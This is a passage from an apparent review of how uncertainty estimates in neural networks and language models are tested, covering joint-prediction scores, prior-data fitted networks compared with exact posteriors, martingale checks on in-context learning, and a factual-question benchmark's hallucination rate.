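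Transductive active learning tests whether the correlations are useful. The researchers know in advance where they will need predictions, and they label the points most informative about those locations. For Gaussian predictions, the information that an observation gives about a target is −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. This is 0.83 nats when r is 0.9 and 0.005 when r is 0.1. One fixed model makes the final predictions, so the methods differ only in which points they select. On synthetic data, the results had a correlation of 0.76 with metacorrelation. Ordinary active learning labels the points with the highest variance, and its results appeared unrelated to the accuracy of those variances.

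Cross-normalised log-likelihood is cheaper and works on real data. It replaces a method's means and standard deviations with those of a reference model and keeps only its correlation matrix C:

XLL = log N(y | μ_ref, S_ref C S_ref)

S_ref is a diagonal matrix of the reference standard deviations. Two methods with the same correlations therefore get the same score, however good their marginal predictions are. Wang and colleagues used batches of five strongly correlated points instead of random ones. No exact reference exists for real data, so they used each method as the reference in turn and averaged the results. The rankings were fairly consistent across references.

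The table gives average ranks on eight standard regression data sets, from 0 for the best method to 6 for the worst. It also shows Naval separately.

| Method | Average rank | Rank on Naval |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.82 | 2.40 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 | 1.23 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 3.33 |
| Function-space variational inference | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Noisy natural gradient (correlated weights) | 3.88 | 4.76 |
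| Bayes by Backprop (MFVI) | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| MC dropout | 4.73 | 1.43 |

Dropout came last on average even though it did well on marginal log-likelihood. Allowing correlations between weights improved on MFVI only a little. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute HMC's lead over the two weight-space variational methods to more accurate inference, but its prior variance was also adjusted to the data, while the variational methods' was kept at 1.

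The deep ensemble did well here, but on the Neural Testbed it did no better than a single network. The two studies used different tasks and amounts of data, and Wang and colleagues removed the effect of marginal predictions. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

### Objections to joint scores

Osband and colleagues tested whether the testbed's ranking depends on how it generates problems by repeating their tests with seven activation functions and with layers of 5 to 100 units. The rankings on joint predictions stayed very similar, while those on marginal predictions sometimes reversed. Together with the results on real data, this is good evidence that the outcome did not depend on one particular random network.

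It doesn't fully answer the related objection that the comparison mixes the benefit of a good prior with the benefit of a good approximation. The best-performing ensemble drew its prior functions from the same process that generated the data, an advantage the plain ensemble didn't have. Giving every method the correct prior would make the test of inference fair.

Estimating p̂ also takes many sampled networks. If labels have almost no noise, each sampled network gives nearly all its probability to one combination of labels. Ten two-class labels have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have over a million, so 1,000 sampled networks may all miss the combination that occurs. Random error in p̂ also makes the estimated loss too high on average, because an underestimate raises the loss more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Dyadic sampling makes p̂ easier to estimate, since two inputs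 with noise-free labels allow only four combinations.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that the test only works for models that can express a joint distribution over outcomes at different inputs. It proposes having models predict pairs of answers to the same input instead. This method can distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin, but it can't test how outcomes at different inputs are related.

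In *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) argue that neither marginal nor joint scores are always better. If a hospital trains a classifier once and uses it on one patient at a time, marginal log-likelihood measures what the hospital needs. Joint scores matter when the model will learn from new data. They also object that dyadic sampling tests learning from only two inputs at a time, and suggest a harder test.

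A model with good joint predictions should be able to learn from new labels without retraining. Each sampled network gets a weight proportional to the probability it assigned to the new labels, and the model's new prediction is the weighted average of the networks' predictions. Kirsch and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 10,000 samples from MC dropout. After five new digits chosen to be informative, reweighting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while retraining raised it by 2.0. With five random digits, reweighting did not change accuracy, while retraining raised it by 1.8 points. They suspect that simple sampling fails when a network has so many parameters, so the failure may come from the sampling estimate as well as from dropout's posterior.

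### Learning joint predictions from marginal losses

A model can learn good joint predictions even if its training loss scores each input separately. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) adds a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one and feeds the epinet a random index. Changing the index changes the predictions at all inputs together. On the Neural Testbed, the epinet matched other methods on single inputs and made better joint predictions with less computation.

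*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies such networks to choosing batches of molecules. The marginal loss reduces uncertainty only near the training data, so the networks rely on prior functions for good joint predictions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes a weather model that also learns joint distributions from a marginal loss. Its random variation acts on the whole forecasting function instead of on each output separately.

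Marginal scores aren't enough for testing, even though a marginal loss may be enough for training. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that these scores can hide inconsistent predictions about a group of people. Suppose two people approach each other in a corridor and always avoid a collision, stepping to either side equally often. A model could give the correct probabilities for each person's path and still predict a collision half the time.

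Success in a sequential task doesn't always show that a method makes good joint predictions either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) searched for the minimum of a function using linearised Laplace, which gives a covariance for every pair of inputs. The method matched or beat a standard Gaussian process on three problems, but they attribute its advantage to the network's accurate mean predictions.

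### Predictions before and after an update

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, test whether a model's current predictions agree, on average, with those it will make after learning more. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance. It also gives a planned experiment equal chances of success and failure, and would change its forecast to 80% after a success or 30% after a failure. The average future forecast is 55%, so the model is incoherent. With exact Bayesian updating, the current forecast always equals the average future forecast.

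To compute the incoherence ratio, the tester draws imaginary data from the model, updates the model on them and records the new predictions. The ratio is the squared gap between the current prediction and the average of the new predictions, divided by the variance of the new predictions. In the example, this is 0.05²/0.25² = 0.04. The method needs no test labels or reference posterior, but every draw requires an update.

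Incoherence can change which data a model selects. One formula for the value of a new observation takes the entropy of the current prediction and subtracts the expected entropy after the update. Another replaces the current prediction with the average future prediction, which gives the same value if the model is coherent. In a linear regression with MFVI, choosing 100 points by the current-entropy formula gave worse results than choosing at random. With the average-future formula, the same approximation nearly matched exact inference, with a log loss only 0.008 nats higher. A bad active-learning result can therefore come from the selection formula as well as from the model's predictions.

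Reason and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 problems modelled on the Neural Testbed. The two formulas chose different data on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the approximate model, and the current-entropy formula had the higher loss on average for every model. With exact inference, the formulas always chose the same data. The incoherence ratio tracked how much the formulas' values differed, but it was uncorrelated with how much loss a disagreement added, which depended on the model's accuracy. Coherence doesn't guarantee good predictions, since exact updating of a badly wrong model is perfectly coherent.

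## Can transformers and language models be tested against exact posteriors?

Most methods described so far train a network on one data set and then approximate a posterior over its weights. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) instead takes a whole data set and a new input x, and directly outputs a predictive distribution for y. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, which uses attention to relate the parts of its input to one another.

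Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. It works with any prior that can generate data sets. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random task from the prior, such as a function, and generate a data set from it.
2. Hide some of the outcomes. Give the network the remaining data D and the inputs x that belong to the hidden outcomes.
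3. Adjust the network's weights φ to lower the loss −log q_φ(y|x,D), where q_φ is the probability the network gave to the hidden outcome y.

Suppose each task is a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the network is given the results of two tosses. Among the simulated coins that land heads twice, 75% land heads again on the third toss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the network gets the best average score on these coins by predicting 75%. This is also the exact predictive probability, and the network can learn it without computing a posterior.

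The same argument works for any prior. If p is the exact predictive distribution and H is its entropy, the average loss is:

E[−log q_φ(y|x,D)] = E[H(p(·|x,D))] + E[KL(p(·|x,D) ‖ q_φ(·|x,D))]

Training can't change the entropy term, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero. The network then outputs the exact predictive distribution for essentially every data set the prior can produce.

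Because the simulated data come from the prior, a higher average log-likelihood means a closer match to the exact posterior, which isn't always true with real data. But the argument describes only the optimum, which a real network may not reach.

### The first comparison with exact answers

Müller and colleagues first tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, whose posteriors have an exact formula. They divided the range of outcomes into intervals that were equally probable under the prior, and the network assigned a probability to each. They also left out the signals that normally mark the order of a transformer's inputs, so reordering the data couldn't change the predictions.

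With two observations, the network's mean and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its average loss stayed close to the exact value on data sets of up to 2,000 observations and got closer when the network trained on more simulated data sets.

They then made the settings of the Gaussian process random, so the predictive distribution no longer had an exact formula. The PFN had a lower loss than the NUTS sampler and was at least 1,000 times faster. Since the data came from the prior, the lower loss means that the PFN was closer to the exact predictive distribution. But comparing the PFN with a less accurate sampler doesn't measure how much error the PFN still has.

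### A stronger reference

In October 2026, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured that remaining error on a current network. By then, PFNs had become a leading method for predicting from tabular data. Their training priors generate tables from random causal graphs, with hidden variables and abrupt jumps. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for such a prior.

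Hülskamp and colleagues therefore kept a realistic generator for the input columns but replaced the rule that produces the labels. The new rule was a random neural network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 8 or 16 ReLU units, which gave the probability of each of two classes. Every weight and bias had a standard Gaussian prior. They also ran a version with simple Gaussian inputs.

They trained a PFN called TabICLv2 from scratch on 3.2 million simulated tables, in up to three sizes, and tested it on 512 new tasks for each width of the labelling network. Each task had between 4 and 4,096 observations. For the reference, they ran the microcanonical sampler described earlier with 24 chains of 60,000 steps per task and kept 1,000 samples from each chain. The reference's score stopped improving after about 12 chains.

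The PFN's average loss was very close to the reference's at every data-set size, though slightly worse. But the PFN made larger errors on a few inputs. With 1,024 or more observations, the 10% of inputs with the largest KL divergence contributed over 80% of the total, and most of them lay near the boundary between the two classes.

Hülskamp and colleagues judged the size of the error by comparing the PFN's divergence from the full reference with a single chain's divergence from it. The table gives the ratio of the two divergences for the largest PFN, trained on two mixes of table sizes.

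| Table sizes in training | Ratio with 64 observations | Ratio with 4,096 observations |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Mostly small | 3.0 | 11 |

The PFN was therefore less accurate on large data sets, especially when it had seen few of them in training. With 4,096 observations, its prediction fell outside the range spanned by the 24 chains on more than a third of inputs, or about two thirds when it had been trained mostly on small data sets. The chains disagree most near the class boundary, so an apparent error on any one input there could come from the chains rather than the PFN. But sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why the PFN's average error was several times that of a single chain.

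A calibration test would not have revealed this problem. With 64 or more observations, both the PFN and the reference were almost perfectly calibrated on average, even though their predictions for particular inputs differed.

The gap between the PFN's predictions and the exact predictive also widened when Hülskamp and colleagues made the Gaussian inputs larger, multiplying them by up to three, because the PFN's training had included few inputs of that size. They generated the labels with the same random networks as before, and the prior over those networks didn't change, so the exact predictive was still the best possible forecast.

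In regression, most of the error at intermediate data-set sizes came from tasks with little noise. The exact posterior narrows quickly on these tasks, but the PFN's median stayed further from the true function and its predictions stayed too wide.

The result also depended on the score. The PFN outputs 999 quantiles, and the density between two neighbouring quantiles is 0.001 divided by the distance between them. If that distance should be 0.01 but the PFN makes it 0.001, the density is ten times too high and the log score changes by 2.3 nats, although the quantiles have barely moved. On CRPS, which doesn't require a density, the PFN nearly matched the reference.

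With the most data, the PFN beat the reference on low-noise tasks. Hülskamp and colleagues attribute this to the reference, which weighted all its chains equally and became too spread out. Part of the PFN's apparent improvement on large data sets is therefore due to the reference getting worse.

### Comparing PFNs with one another

For the more complicated priors used in practice, Hülskamp and colleagues trained several PFNs independently and measured how much they disagreed. Suppose the exact probability of a class is 0.7, and two PFNs give 0.6 and 0.8. Their average KL error is 0.025 nats, and averaging their predictions removes it. If both give 0.8, they agree, but each has an error of 0.028 nats that averaging doesn't reduce. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors that differ between PFNs, but not errors they share.

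On real tables, pairs of small TabICLv2 networks chose different classes for 9.1% of test rows after training on about 10,000 simulated data sets. Training on many more data sets reduced this only to 7.6%. In a separate comparison, using six times as many weights reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between real tables and the prior, so it doesn't directly measure the distance from the exact predictive distribution.

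Averaging the networks still improved predictions. An ensemble of eight full-size PFNs beat its average member on all 51 data sets in one collection. Sampling or variational inference over the PFN's own weights added little.

None of these comparisons tests whether the prior suits the real data.

### Puzzles with known posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested which kinds of network can learn exact inference at all. They trained small networks on four tasks:

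- **Matching:** A secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, so the exact answer gives each of them 25%.
- **Hidden states:** A system moves at random between five hidden states and produces one of five symbols at each step. The network is told the probabilities for that system, and must keep updating its beliefs about the current state.
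- **Regression:** The network sees six noisy observations from a linear function with three unknown weights, then predicts another outcome.
- **Recall:** The network sees 16 pairs of symbols, then one symbol from a pair, and must give its partner. This tests memory and has no uncertainty to estimate.

The matching task has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and every training example used a new one, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising them.

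Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the difference in entropy between a network's predictions and the exact ones. Very different predictions, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared the full distributions for the transformers. The average KL divergence was 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the matching task and 0.0001 nats in the hidden-state task.

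They also report an average total variation of 0.018 for the hidden-state task. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats implies a total variation of at most about 0.007, so the two figures can't both describe the same predictions, though both indicate a small error.

The next table compares four designs. An LSTM is an older network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Mamba also keeps a summary but is more flexible in what it stores. An MLP is a plain network that receives the whole sequence at once. The first two columns show the average entropy error in bits.

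| Network | Matching | Hidden states | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The LSTM could track which outputs had already appeared, but it did no better than the MLP when the hidden state kept changing. In the regression task, the transformer's KL divergence was 0.034 nats and the MLP's was 0.22.

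Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the designs differ in which parts of Bayesian inference they can do. The large failures support this, at least for the paper's training procedure. Mamba's lead over the transformer on hidden states is weaker evidence. Another transformer of almost the same size, tuned for that task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the transformer's error in the table. Training can therefore matter more than the choice between those two designs.

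Longer sequences were a harder test. The tuned transformer, trained on sequences of 20 steps, had an error of only 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A version without attention in its top two layers was almost exact at 20 steps, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error at 50 steps was 1.79 bits. This is a large error, because the entropy of five symbols can be at most 2.32 bits.

### Language models and the martingale check

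A language model can also learn from data in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, it can predict the next coin toss from a list of earlier results. But nobody chose a prior for the model, so there is no single exact predictive distribution to compare its predictions with.

Researchers can instead test a property that every exact predictive has when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Given n observations, the prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

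p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Suppose a coin has landed heads twice in three tosses, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The exact probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5. Another head would raise it to 4/6, and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The average prediction after the next toss is therefore (3/5)(4/6) + (2/5)(3/6) = 3/5, the same as the current one. A sequence of predictions with this property is called a martingale. Reason and colleagues' coherence test uses this principle.

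Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate why this matters with a drug trial. After 50 of 100 patients, a company uses a language model to simulate the other 50, then uses the simulated results to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the drug may look better or worse without any new data.

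Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a set of observations, let it generate more, and repeated this many times. They checked whether the average of the generated values changed along the sequence, and whether later changes were related to earlier values. To estimate how much variation to expect by chance, they sampled a simple Bayesian model in the same way.

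With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for some coins. Failures became more common when the models generated 100 tosses. In one test with Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

Long sequences are a demanding test, because small mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences, but still concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

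Passing the check wouldn't prove the opposite, because a model that always gives heads a 50% chance passes even if it ignores every toss. Falck and colleagues therefore also measured whether uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as the prompt grew. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to that rate. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

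### How much does a violation cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, since reordering the examples in a prompt can change the prediction. They argue that it is better to ask how much this departure from Bayesian prediction increases log loss. When the data come from a Bayesian reference model, the expected increase is again a sum of KL divergences, one for each prediction.

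Part of this error comes from using a single order of the examples. Averaging the predictions over many orders removes that part, and averaging also helps when PFNs disagree.

Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on random sequences of symbols. With 256 examples and two symbols, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. With the same number of examples and four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures include a small adjustment that stops any symbol from getting a probability near zero.

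The losses are small, but so much data leaves little uncertainty about the right answer. The smaller model's probabilities for two symbols were off by about four percentage points on average. After 256 tosses, the exact posterior for a coin's bias has a standard deviation of about three points at most. The model therefore forecast well by log loss, but its average error was larger than the exact posterior's standard deviation.

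With that much data, most reasonable methods also give nearly the same forecast. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a non-Bayesian rule that uses the observed frequencies as its predictions. After one head, that rule gives heads a probability of 100%, while their Bayesian reference gives 75%. The language models were closer to the Bayesian answer, most clearly with few examples.

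These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues, because a model can predict the next observation well and still drift when it generates a long sequence from its own predictions. That drift is a problem for the drug company in the example, which needs the whole sequence to be sound, but not for someone who wants a single forecast.

### Separating noise from lack of data

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a language model's uncertainty due to noise from its uncertainty due to lack of data in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. A Bayesian neural network can do this by comparing networks sampled from its posterior, but a language model has no such samples. Their method adds imaginary questions to the prompt, has the model answer them, and measures how uncertain it still is about the original question. The remaining entropy, averaged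 over the imaginary answers, is an upper bound on the uncertainty due to noise.

If a coin's unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the entropy of the first toss is 0.69 nats, of which 0.50 is noise and 0.19 comes from not knowing the bias. The average remaining entropy is 0.64 nats after one imaginary toss and 0.61 after two. Both values are correct upper limits on the noise, but they are well above 0.50, so the method would underestimate how much the model could learn. Jayasekera and colleagues search for imaginary questions that lower the limit as far as possible.

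The limit is guaranteed only if the model behaves like a Bayesian one. To get closer to that, they shuffle the examples in the prompt and average the predictions. They also reject imaginary questions that change the model's average prediction too much, a form of the martingale check. They report that the estimates behaved much like those of a Bayesian model on synthetic data, and helped with bandit problems and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. These results show that the estimates are useful, but not that they are the right size.

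### How often does a model guess?

Companies and users usually judge deployed language models by benchmarks, which need no posterior. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions, each asked once. A model may answer or decline. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is:

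wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Carbon led with 54 and Fable scored 46, which makes it possible to work out the missing figures approximately:

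| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Fable answered more questions correctly but gave over four times as many wrong answers. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

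The rate can also change a lot while knowledge changes little. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, though accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model declined to answer far more of the questions it would have got wrong.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so a model with a lower rate can still be wrong more often when it answers. Suppose one model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines 150. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and 82% of its answers are right. If another model gets 400 right, gets 150 wrong and declines 450, its rate is 25%, but only 73% of its answers are right.

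The rate also does not measure calibration, because the benchmark records a model's answers but not the probabilities it assigns to them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and assigns that probability to each of its answers. Its expected net score is 20 if it answers everything and zero if it declines everything, so it should answer. About 40% of its answers will be wrong, and because it never declines, its hallucination rate will be 100% even though it is perfectly calibrated.
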